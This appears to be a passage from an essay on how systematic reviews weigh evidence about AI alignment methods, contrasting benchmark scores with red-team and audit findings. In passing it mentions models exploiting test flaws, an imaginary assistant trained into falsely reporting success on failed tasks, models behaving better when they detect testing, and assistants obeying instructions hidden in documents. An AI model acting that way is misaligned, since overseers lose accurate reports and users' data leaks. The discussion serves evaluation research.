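Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started with 2,666 papers from databases and 117 from the citation search, and relied on peer review to ensure a basic standard of quality. They acknowledge that this misses much of the work that appears in preprints, company publications and online forums. Their search ended in November 2023, well before Marks and colleagues ran the first large auditing game, so including these sources would have added red-team reports but probably few alignment audits. They did add preprints from laboratories' websites in their later comparison of safety and ethics research.

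The largest group of papers in their review deals with noise and outliers, for instance how to train a classifier when some examples are mislabeled. Researchers can score such work easily by adding noise and measuring accuracy. But the search terms may explain part of the group's size, because any word beginning with "robust" was enough to match the safety part of the query. The review describes what researchers work on and does not estimate which methods work best.

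*EvalSafetyGap* covers eight subjects, one of which includes red teaming, so a paper about an expert red-team exercise could count as a primary study. System cards could not count as primary studies, and the survey tracked 24 system cards, evaluation reports and similar documents separately, keeping 11 as background. It treats a METR report on models that exploited flaws in their tests as an example of what can happen, not as an estimate of how often it happens.

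It makes sense to keep such documents apart, because a system card is an authoritative record of how a company says it tested a model but not independent evidence that the model is safer than a competitor's. That reason applies less to METR, which doesn't develop the models it tests, yet its report went into the same category. If METR's researchers had written up the same cases as a conference paper, the paper could have counted as primary evidence.

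*EvalSafetyGap* doesn't combine its results into one estimate, because the studies used different benchmarks, attackers and judges. For each attack, the survey records the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts where possible. If a paper left out these details, the survey keeps only a narrower claim in words. It doesn't treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence when the judge or the number of attempts is unclear. A badly documented score is therefore used much like a red-team finding, as evidence that something can happen but not as a reliable measure of how often.

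### "Empirical" does not mean "scored"

Lemofouet and colleagues excluded non-empirical work from their review. This rule removes theory and opinion pieces but not red-team reports, which are empirical even if they contain no numbers. The review discusses a study in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. That study contributed examples, as the imaginary company's specialists did when they found the leaking payroll file.

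The review puts these examples beside precise figures. In one study, harmful requests translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safety training 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for languages with plenty of training text. In another, a training method reduced toxic output in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, by 99%. The review's methods section describes no appraisal of study quality, so readers get little help in deciding how far to trust either the 99% figure or the examples from Hausa, and those in a hurry will probably remember the figure rather than the examples.

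The review may also have excluded some relevant studies before anyone read them. A program that filtered by year and keywords cut about 1,300 papers to 242. Claude Sonnet then selected 70 of those, and the team chose the final 50. The team checked the papers that Claude had rejected and found none that it needed, but it does not report checking the papers that the program had removed.

Reviewers can choose to include theory. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) sorted its papers into types, including proposals for how to think about the problem. It coded parts of 172 papers and the full text of 85, and concluded that the field consists largely of such proposals and of new methods. A review limited to empirical work would have missed much of this material.

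### Searching without the right words

Dantas and colleagues had the broadest inclusion rules of the four systematic reviews. They accepted experiments, descriptions of tools, surveys and position papers, whether or not a journal or conference had published them. But their eight main search strings concern formal verification, runtime monitoring and similar topics, and none includes red teaming, audits or interviews. A report by experts who broke into an AI agent could have qualified, but the search was unlikely to find it.

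The survey then lists adversarial testing of complete verification systems as a gap in the research. It may well be one, but the search had no term for this kind of testing, so it could have missed existing work.

The survey missed many studies even on its central subject. One author had done all the original screening, so in September 2026 three of the authors repeated the search with the same strings and independently screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed unanimously on 32 of them, with a kappa of 0.81. All three accepted 20 studies that had already been available in May, but the original survey had included only ten of those. The repeat search found only 13 of the survey's 38 studies. The high kappa shows that the three screeners applied the rules similarly, but it does not show how many studies both searches missed. Dantas and colleagues report the missing studies but left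 them out of the survey because adding them later would have broken its protocol.

Reviewers who search for red teaming by name find it. For their 2026 study of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues found 38 manual exercises by starting with works listed in earlier reviews, searching for "red-teaming" and "automated red-teaming", and following citations. They searched arXiv, Google Scholar and the ACM Digital Library, all of which Dantas and colleagues also used. But a better search can't recover details that a company never published. The 2026 study could cover only public reports, and some of those mention red teaming without describing the testers' instructions.

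A review of red teaming can also concentrate on the part that is easiest to score. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) follows PRISMA, the widely used guidelines for reporting systematic reviews, but mainly covers automated methods. Manual red teaming comes up under the question of whether automated testing is necessary and sufficient. Readers would learn little from the review about what human experts find.

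### Quality ratings that favour benchmarks

Reviewers still have to judge the quality of the qualitative studies they include. Dantas and colleagues considered whether each study's tests matched real risks, whether its comparisons were sound, how widely its results might apply and whether it disclosed failures. They rated 6 studies at low risk of bias, 14 at moderate risk and 12 at high risk. The other 6 contained no claim that could be rated this way.

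They describe the low-risk studies as large benchmark papers that cover many models and several domains. High-risk studies, they say, have features such as testing in a single domain, claiming effectiveness without numbers, and relying on an AI judge with no independent check. A careful account of how three experts spent two weeks attacking one AI office assistant would probably do badly by these standards, even if every fault they found was real.

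AgentHarm met the same standards and is in the low-risk group, but it has a serious weakness. Its main score doesn't distinguish a safe model from an unskilled one. The reviewers considered four things, including whether a test matches real risks, but the published rating sheet gives only an overall rating for AgentHarm, so readers can't see how it did on that point.

Constitutional AI, in which a model rates answers against written principles, is in the high-risk group, but this doesn't mean that the technique fails. The low-risk benchmark papers unsurprisingly got better ratings, since they mostly claim that certain models got certain scores, which is much easier to establish than that a form of training makes models safer.

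Dantas and colleagues also graded the certainty of nine main claims, and seven received the lowest of four grades. The nine claims concern topics such as benchmark scores, runtime controls and the accuracy of translations into formal logic, and none concerns the effect of alignment training. The survey includes two studies of such training, but its grades don't cover the certainty of the evidence from either.

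Some reviewers use quality scores to exclude studies. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) scored 88 eligible studies on six criteria and dropped 14. Its replication package includes the scores for all 88, so someone could check whether the rejected studies relied more on qualitative evidence. If so, the scoring removed evidence that the reviewers could have kept with a warning.

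Bengio and colleagues could use any evidence they thought relevant, including system cards and company reports. They draw on red-team findings when they discuss techniques, and they warn readers not to treat a red team's null result as proof of low risk. They call adversarial training effective against misuse but add that models remain vulnerable. One of their sources is a public exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

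They call feedback training "effective", content filters "very effective" and sandboxing "effective", but don't grade the strength of the evidence for each. Their only citation for the claim that feedback training teaches models beneficial behaviour is the work they cite for the technique itself. They mark that work with an asterisk, which means it came from an AI company or was written mostly by company staff. The asterisks are useful, and few reviews have anything like them, but readers must decide for themselves how much less to trust the marked sources.

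A large panel of experts, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, commented on the draft, as did companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers kept full control of the content. Such a process can catch mistakes and bring in evidence that database searches miss. But the description of the process gives no rules for finding or selecting studies, so nobody can repeat the selection or tell whether the writers overlooked an audit or read it and left it out.

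### Policy documents give a different picture

Measurable research doesn't dominate every kind of literature. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 recommended ways of reducing AI risk from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers.

| Category | Recommendations | Share | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% | 12 of 13 |
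| Risk management | 125 | 15% | 13 of 13 |
| Model safety engineering | 38 | 5% | 7 of 13 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 1% | 5 of 13 |

Testing and auditing was the largest category, with 14 times as many recommendations as model alignment. The text of the study puts model alignment at under 1% of recommendations, but 9 of 831 is 1.1%. Among the conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted, alignment training was far more common than auditing. Someone who judged the field by policy documents would therefore think it was mostly about checking models, even though the conference papers are more about training them.

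The figures don't show that policymakers prefer evidence that is hard to score, because "testing and auditing" covers any systematic evaluation of an AI system or of a company's compliance, including both benchmarks and expert investigations. Saeri and colleagues also found that documents used "red teaming" to mean different activities by different people. Alignment's small share depends partly on definitions too, because methods that constrain a model's behaviour could count as safety engineering.

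The numbers also depend on how each document divides up its advice. A standards body might list ten kinds of test as ten recommendations and mention all alignment training in one. Two documents, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the UK government, supplied 373 of the 831 recommendations, or 45%. Saeri and colleagues chose 13 widely discussed documents instead of searching systematically, so a different selection could have changed the ranking.

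A recommendation is not evidence that a practice works. Saeri and colleagues didn't assess effectiveness, and they warn that how often documents mention a practice doesn't necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it. If twelve documents recommend audits because each copied the idea from an earlier one, the repetition adds no evidence that audits work.

### The search for a meta-analysis

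Three searches of the preprint archive arXiv in early December 2026 found no meta-analysis that combined published studies of alignment techniques. Such a meta-analysis would show directly how reviewers combine scored results and what they do with evidence that has no score. The searches looked for meta-analyses of safety training based on human preferences, of defences against jailbreaks, and of AI safety interventions in general, among papers from mid-2024 or 2025 onwards. They didn't cover PubMed, the general web or earlier papers, so one could still exist.

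The closest match was *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025). It uses a standard method for combining studies to combine results from the team's own experiments on several models. Even these results differed from model to model. Training with yes-or-no ratings raised one model's score by 1.0% and lowered another's by 1.9%. Results from different teams, each with its own tests and attacks, would probably vary more.

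Such variation doesn't always stop researchers from pooling results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined 12 results, although an estimated 76% of the variation between them came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Most persuasion researchers measure whether people change their minds or behaviour, which gives them an advantage over alignment researchers, who have no outcome so widely shared.

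Meta-analysts can also test for some of the publication bias that would exaggerate how well the imaginary technique B works. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a meta-analysis of collaboration between people and AI that updates itself as new papers appear. In its 26 October 2026 run, smaller experiments reported larger benefits from working with AI, as we would expect if small studies are published mainly when their results are impressive. A second check found no missing experiments, so the size of any bias is unclear. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) applies a similar correction to estimates of how design choices affect a model's accuracy, but notes that it can't account for designs that nobody trained or reported.

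These checks require an uncertainty estimate from each study. Many alignment papers may not provide one, if they resemble the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed.

A single team can avoid some of these problems by testing several techniques under the same conditions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compared several ways of training on preferences by scoring the resulting models on factual accuracy, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity, with an AI judge and some human checks. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, did best on safety. DPO and KTO, which needs only a verdict of good or bad on each answer, did best on factual accuracy. No method did best on all five qualities. The comparison is fairer than one between papers from different teams, but it covers only the qualities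 that the team chose to score. None of the five scores was designed to reveal whether a method had also taught its model to report success on failed tasks, as the imaginary company's training did.

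## What can a systematic review of alignment methods conclude?

A reviewer who has only benchmark scores can still reach a sound conclusion if it is narrow enough. Suppose three laboratories train models on human feedback, and all three models then refuse harmful requests more often on benchmarks. The reviewer can conclude that the training raised refusals on those tests in those models. The reviewer would need much more evidence, including some that isn't benchmark scores, to conclude that the training makes AI products safer.

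| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The method improved this score on these models | A comparison of the same models with and without the method, with a margin of error |
| It improves this score on other models too | Repeats by other teams, on models from different developers, including recent ones |
| It improves the behaviour that the score represents | Unseen tests with other scoring methods, and checks that greater ability or excessive refusal doesn't explain the gain |
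| It improves that behaviour in products | Before-and-after comparisons in several products, or data from real use |
| It makes deployed models safer | An open-ended search for new faults, and a judgment of whether they outweigh the gain |

The imaginary company's refusal scores supported the conclusion in the top row. Auditors then discovered that the same training had taught the assistant to report success on failed tasks, which cast doubt on the conclusion in the bottom row, though the one in the top row was still true. A review that excludes open-ended searches can't support the bottom-row conclusion, however many scored studies it includes.

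Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar rule for their four levels of evidence. Evidence from one level is enough to support a claim about that level, but it sets only an upper bound on claims about higher levels. The upper bound isn't strict, because good software can make a product better than the model alone, as the right instructions did for one model in the researchers' experiment.

They also offer a short form for papers that claim a model is aligned. Researchers state the level of the claim, the training and scores, any evidence from conversations, the software around the model, the setting, and which combinations of these the evidence covers. "Not measured" is an acceptable answer. If a paper gives that answer for every item about real use and still claims that its method makes products safe, readers can see that the claim goes beyond the evidence.

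One objection is that only tests of models and single responses are cheap enough for many laboratories to repeat. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that comparable results matter, but think researchers too often prefer them to valid ones. They suggest that laboratories agree on fixed sets of instructions to make tests of whole conversations comparable too.

### Four verdicts

A reviewer may find that a technique works, that it doesn't work, that nobody has assessed it, or that somebody has assessed it in a form the review couldn't include. A phrase such as "no evidence of benefit" could describe any of the last three, so readers can't tell which one the reviewer found.

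A reviewer has to decide the smallest improvement worth having in order to separate techniques that work from those that don't. Suppose it is 0.1 standard deviations. The ten studies of the imaginary technique A gave a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.46, so it works, at least as measured by that score. If another technique had an interval of −0.05 to 0.07, the reviewer could say it doesn't work, because even the upper end is too small to matter. Technique B had an interval of −0.02 to 0.82, so it could be useless or excellent, and the reviewer should call the question unsettled. Someone who reads "no significant effect" as "doesn't work" would reject B because its studies were small.

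A reviewer can say that nobody has assessed a technique only if the search used terms that would find such assessments and covered the sources where they would appear. Dantas and colleagues, for instance, listed adversarial testing as a research gap, but their search had no term for it.

Reviewers can at least describe the assessments they exclude. Under the PRISMA guidelines, they should cite studies that they excluded after reading them in full and give their reasons. Dantas and colleagues could list their nine only by category, because they hadn't kept the individual records. Reviewers of the imaginary company's training method might write: "Two companies audited models trained this way, and one found false reports of success. We excluded both audits because neither described its methods." Readers would then know that the side effect is possible and where to look for more.

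### The inverse evidence law

Public health researchers have worried for decades about how inclusion rules affect a review. In *Systematic reviews of health effects of social interventions*, Ogilvie, Egan and colleagues (2005) examined their own decisions about which studies to include in a review on transport. They warned that selecting strictly by study design could reinforce an "inverse evidence law" (a phrase associated with Don Nutbeam), under which we know least about the measures most likely to influence whole populations. They also argued that a review can be useful without producing an average effect, for example by mapping the evidence and its gaps.

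*Different scientific approaches are needed to generate stronger evidence for population health* (White and Adams, 2018) gives tobacco taxes and limits on tobacco marketing as examples of such measures. Researchers can randomly assign people to a stop-smoking course, but they rarely control a tax. *Applying a complex systems-informed approach to population health interventions* calls the result an "evaluative bias" towards methods that suit traditional study designs.

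Effect sizes can mislead here as well. Suppose a course helps 10% of 1,000 smokers to quit, while a tax helps 1% of a million. The course has ten times the effect per person, but the tax produces 10,000 former smokers and the course only 100. *Using natural experimental studies to guide public health action* (Ogilvie, Adams and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about preventing chronic disease, and says that evidence on easily evaluated methods tends to overshadow evidence on other methods.

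The parallel with alignment is incomplete. Public health researchers have independent reasons, such as reach, to think that population-wide measures work well. Nobody has a similar reason to think that alignment techniques work better when their effects are hard to measure. The law is therefore a reason for reviewers to look for neglected techniques, but not to assume that those techniques are good.

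Public health researchers increasingly study natural experiments, in which a government or company changes something and researchers compare what happens with and without the change. An AI company could provide one by giving a newly trained model to some users a month before the others. The comparison would be most useful if the company had changed only one part of the training, but new models usually differ from their predecessors in many ways.

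### Grading scored results

Medical reviewers have to combine trials that differ in quality and may not include the kind of patients a doctor is treating. Many of them use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of each estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* (Lewin, Booth and colleagues, 2018) lists the five things that reviewers then assess: bias within the studies, inconsistency between them, imprecision, how directly they address the question, and publication bias. Reviewers grade benefits and harms separately, so they might have moderate certainty that a training method raises refusals but very low certainty about its effect on honesty.

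Dantas and colleagues used GRADE to rate the certainty of claims about AI agents. One claim comes from a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly. They started the claim's rating at high, then lowered it one level because the study used a single set-up and gave no margin of error, another because it covered only a narrow kind of task, and a third because nobody had repeated it, which left the rating at very low.

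They started every claim at high partly because a benchmark has fixed tasks and automatic scoring, which makes it more like a controlled study than a loose collection of cases. They advise readers who would rather start at low to reduce each grade by one level. But low is two levels below high, so starting there would put all nine claims at very low, the bottom grade, including the two they graded moderate.

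Automatic scoring is a poor reason to give evidence a higher starting grade. Alignment researchers, unlike doctors, can copy a model exactly, train one copy and compare the two. This makes it much easier to attribute a difference to the training, whether people or software do the scoring. If red teamers attacked both copies in random order without knowing which was which, their findings would deserve the same starting grade as benchmark results. Reviewers can avoid building measurability bias into their rules by basing the starting grade on how the comparison was made instead of how the results were scored.

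GRADE fits alignment badly in other ways. A drug stays the same after its trial, but developers replace their models within months, and a technique that worked on an old model may not work on a new one. Reviewers can downgrade old evidence as indirect, though they will often have to guess by how much. Models that detect tests are a bigger problem. If all the models in a review behave better because they detect that they are being tested, the studies will be biased in the same direction and their results will agree, so a reviewer who checks only for inconsistency will miss the bias.

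GRADE also asks about publication bias, which Dantas and colleagues did not rate for individual claims because they had no unpublished results to compare.

### Findings without numbers, and numbers that don't combine

A companion system, GRADE-CERQual, covers findings from qualitative research such as interviews. Reviewers use it to grade their confidence that a finding reasonably represents what it describes. Lewin and colleagues define four components of this assessment: the methodological limitations of the studies, coherence (how well the data fit the finding), adequacy (how rich and plentiful the data are) and relevance to the review's question.

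Suppose a reviewer has red-team reports on six AI office assistants, and four of the reports describe an assistant that obeyed instructions hidden in a document. The reviewer's finding is that such assistants sometimes obey hidden instructions. Two reports leave out what the testers were told to do, which raises some concerns about method. The evidence is coherent, since the four accounts describe much the same failure, and the data are fairly rich, with full records of the attacks. Relevance is the weak point, because three of the six products have since switched to newer models. The reviewer might settle on moderate confidence that such assistants can fail in this way, but would still have no estimate of how often they do.

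CERQual is a method for rating confidence in findings from reviews of qualitative research. It was designed for findings about people's views and experiences, whereas an alignment audit might report that a model leaked a payroll file. It is also meant for well-conducted reviews that explain their methods, and for users who understand qualitative research, which few alignment researchers have trained in. Its developers have considered adding a fifth component to account for findings that never get published. Alignment reviewers would need that component because companies choose which of their audits to release.

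Scored studies can also be hard to combine if their outcomes differ too much or their reports leave out details needed to combine them. *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews* is a guideline for reporting how reviewers grouped and combined the studies in this situation, and what the limitations are. It doesn't cover qualitative data, so a review of alignment methods may need both this guideline and CERQual.

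One option that the guideline mentions is to count how many studies point in each direction. If a technique had no effect, each study would be as likely to find an improvement as a decline, and at least nine out of ten would find an improvement only about 1% of the time:

$$\frac{10+1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.011$$

If nine of the ten studies found an improvement, a reviewer could therefore conclude that the technique probably does something, even if every study used a different scale. The count doesn't show how large the effect is or distinguish technique A from technique C, which improves scores only because the model has learned what the test rewards. The conclusion also depends on the ten studies being independent.

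### When ten studies amount to two

Alignment studies often share a benchmark, an AI judge or a base model. If a shared judge overrates polite answers, every study that uses it will overrate a technique that makes models polite. Suppose ten studies test a useless technique, and their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between any two studies. The chance that at least nine of them find an improvement is about 18%, compared with about 1% if the errors were independent.

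Correlation also reduces how much the studies tell us about the size of an effect. The formula for combining tests with correlated errors applies to studies as well, and gives an effective number of independent studies. For $n$ equally precise studies whose errors correlate at $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten studies with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as $10/(1+9\times0.5)$, or about 1.8, independent ones. At the same correlation, a hundred studies provide as much as just under 2. With a correlation of 0.1, ten provide as much as about 5.3.

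A standard meta-analysis wouldn't reveal the problem. Each study of technique A reports a standard error of 0.1, which reflects only its own sample of test cases. Suppose the shared judge adds an error of the same typical size that is identical in all ten studies, so that the total errors of any two studies have a correlation of 0.5. The standard calculation still produces an interval of 0.34 to 0.46, but one that accounts for the judge's error runs from about 0.19 to 0.61. The ten results will also look consistent, because an error they all share doesn't make them differ.

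Ten more studies with the same judge would raise the effective number only from 1.8 to 1.9. If five of the original ten had used a second judge with unrelated errors, the effective number would be 3.3. A funder who wants to know whether a technique works should therefore pay for a new way of measuring the technique's effect before paying for more studies with the same judge.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and no published estimate for alignment studies seems to exist. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicts agreement between benchmarks, which gives some reason to expect a substantial correlation. Reviewers could estimate it roughly by having people rescore a sample of answers from each study and checking whether the judge's mistakes favour the same technique in every study. Until then, they can at least report how many different benchmarks, judges and base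 models the studies used, alongside the number of studies.

### What the CAST trial taught doctors

A heart attack can leave a patient with frequent extra heartbeats. In the 1980s, doctors could suppress these extra beats with drugs such as flecainide and encainide, and they hoped this would prevent sudden death. The number of extra beats was a surrogate endpoint, something researchers measure because it is quicker or easier to observe than the outcome patients care about.

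The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that hope. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, researchers gave one of the two drugs to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm. Yet *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats. Researchers later stopped a second trial, of a related drug, because it also increased deaths.

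More studies of extra heartbeats would have kept making the drugs look better, and only a trial that counted deaths could show that they were harmful. Benchmark scores are surrogates in the same sense, so a reviewer who wants to rely on one should ask whether anyone has compared changes in the score with changes in behaviour after release. OpenAI made this comparison for its sets of deliberately difficult prompts and found that they were a poor guide to changes in behaviour after release. It compared whole releases, so the result doesn't show how well such prompts would measure the effect of a single training method.

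The 2026 review argues that some doctors also concluded too much from CAST, extending its results to many other kinds of heart disease that the trial hadn't covered. Similarly, one misleading benchmark doesn't discredit all the others. Even a score that is a bad guide for one technique may be a good guide for another, just as extra heartbeats might have been a good guide for a drug that worked differently from those in CAST.

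Alignment researchers can't copy CAST for the outcomes that worry them most. CAST settled its question because enough patients died within ten months, but researchers can't wait for catastrophes and count them. Unlike a heart, a model may also behave better because it is in a trial. Companies could run such trials for ordinary faults, such as false reports of success, by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a model and comparing how often each version misleads them.

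### A summary table

CERQual reviewers summarise each finding in a table, with their confidence in it and their reasons. The table below does this for findings about a training method, expert red teaming and audits by an AI agent. The grades are judgments, and another reviewer could defend different ones.

| Method | Main evidence | Confidence | An honest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on advice about ethical dilemmas | Kutasov and colleagues cut misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas from 22% to about 1% in Claude Sonnet 4, and broader automated audits improved | Low for the test score, very low for current products | This training made one older model behave much better in tests, but we don't know how much it changes products in use. |
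| Expert red teaming | Accounts of exercises on many products, and defences that passed fixed tests but failed against testers who adapted | Moderate that it finds faults that fixed tests miss, very low that a clean report means a safe model | Red teams find serious faults that fixed tests miss, but we don't know how many they overlook. |
| Alignment audit by an AI agent | In AuditBench, the agent found 58% of planted faults with the best extra tool and 35.5% with chat alone | Low for planted faults, very low for natural ones | An AI auditor can find many planted faults, but it does worse when models have learned to hide them, and we don't know how it does on natural faults. |

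The training result starts with a high grade because the researchers compared versions of the same model. It loses one level because it comes from a single study and another because the developer tested its own method on its own model, which leaves the grade at low. For current products, the evidence is also indirect, so the grade drops to very low. The audit result also loses two levels because it comes from one study of one base model. Red teaming gets a moderate grade because different teams describe similar experiences, though many reports omit the testers' instructions.

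The table doesn't rank the three, because they do different jobs. Models can become safer when their developers use red teams or audits. For example, Anthropic changed its training after an assessment exposed agentic misalignment. But nobody seems to have compared developers who act on such findings with similar ones who don't, so a review should report the average benefit as unassessed.

### From a review to a decision about one model

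A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs more than a review of methods. One tool for this decision is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that engineers accept both numbers and qualitative reasoning in safety cases, as long as the argument connects the evidence to the claim.

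They find that connection missing in some alignment work. In one published example, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough. They also object that many AI safety cases treat a finished model as safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but they argue for safety mainly from their design decisions. A safety case can still become what critics call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

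If a developer argues that a model is honest because of its training, a graded review could supply part of the argument by showing how well that training has worked elsewhere. The developer would then have to explain why this model should be similar.

### Navaie's reporting code

Reviewers can grade only what researchers report. Navaie proposes ECAISA, a code for alignment research with eight principles: transparency, full reporting, claims in proportion to the evidence, independent verification, care of data and code, red teaming, an account of uncertainty, and relevance to decisions. A reader scores a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle.

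More consequential claims have to meet more requirements. Researchers exploring an idea need only label their conjectures, list what they are unsure of, and disclose conflicts of interest. To claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures, they would need a red-team report, an account of the uncertainty, and either an independent replication or a deliberate attempt by others to refute the result. Claims that justify a release would have to meet all eight principles, unless publishing the details poses a documented danger.

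Several parts of the code would help reviewers tell the four verdicts apart. Researchers would have to report failures, which would make it easier to recognise techniques that don't work. If they withheld a dangerous finding, they would have to disclose that it exists, what type of material they withheld and when they would reconsider, so reviewers would know that an assessment had taken place. To discourage empty compliance, a lottery would select some of the stronger claims for independent checking. Navaie also suggests that funders spend 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent results.

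Navaie tried the scoring on eight influential papers. All eight got 0 for both full reporting and their account of uncertainty. Navaie also describes independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages are 0.75 for feedback training and 1 for interpretability and robustness. A score of 1 means the original team did strong checks but outsiders did none, so the papers scored better than "near zero" suggests, though hardly any of their points came from outside checks.

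The trial shows only that people can apply the scoring. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed on 83% of the 24 scores (weighted kappa 0.79), which is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to establish reliability. Nobody has tested whether papers with higher scores are more likely to be right. Navaie acknowledges both limits and proposes larger trials. Following the code would also take time and money, and a laboratory that adopted it alone would spend both while its competitors did not. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and regulators to require it.

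The code could also add to measurability bias. When papers are scored on whether their claims are in proportion to their evidence, a paper gets 0 if it makes "largely qualitative claims without clear metrics or baselines". A careful account of how an assistant leaked a payroll file might score 2 for red teaming but 0 on this criterion, even if it claimed only that the leak had happened. A better rule would give full marks to any paper whose claims go no further than its evidence, with or without numbers.

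### Does admitting judgment let in weak evidence?

Some researchers would rather exclude expert judgment altogether. A benchmark has published rules that anyone can check, while an expert may be careless, biased or paid by the developer. If reviewers accept opinions and anecdotes, companies with good writers could make any technique look effective.

Including expert findings is risky, but excluding them doesn't remove judgment from a review. Reviewers still have to decide which benchmarks matter, how well they represent behaviour and which studies are similar enough to combine. Lewin and colleagues observe that people who use qualitative findings often judge them informally anyway. Others then can't see how they did it, and two people may apply different standards without noticing. If reviewers grade the findings explicitly, critics can dispute the grades.

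Reviewers can also limit the conclusions they draw from weak evidence. A well-documented leak can refute a claim of safety, but reviewers shouldn't treat an expert's favourable opinion as proof of safety, and should give it little weight unless the expert's methods have found known faults before. Companies would then gain little by commissioning flattering audits. Reviewers should set such rules before they see the results, and have two people grade each finding independently.

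How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. *Evidence-Based Public Health*, a 2017 editorial, describes how Australian officials relied mainly on expert opinion, qualitative research and weaker statistical studies to design programmes to reduce smoking among Indigenous people. Rigorous trials are difficult in small, hard-to-reach communities, and doing nothing risked leaving a serious health gap in place. The editorial adds that doctors usually keep to existing practice until there is proof that a new treatment works, while public health officials often start by believing that present conditions need to change.

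AI developers face both kinds of decision. A single red-team report is reason enough to stop an assistant from obeying instructions in invoices, because the repair takes little work and the leak could be serious. Developers should require far stronger evidence that new training has made the assistant trustworthy before giving it control of payments. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Schünemann, Fretheim and Oxman, 2006) treats the quality of evidence and the strength of a recommendation as separate grades. A review that graded them separately could strongly recommend the repair on the basis of one report, and still give very low certainty to any estimate of how often the leak would have happened.
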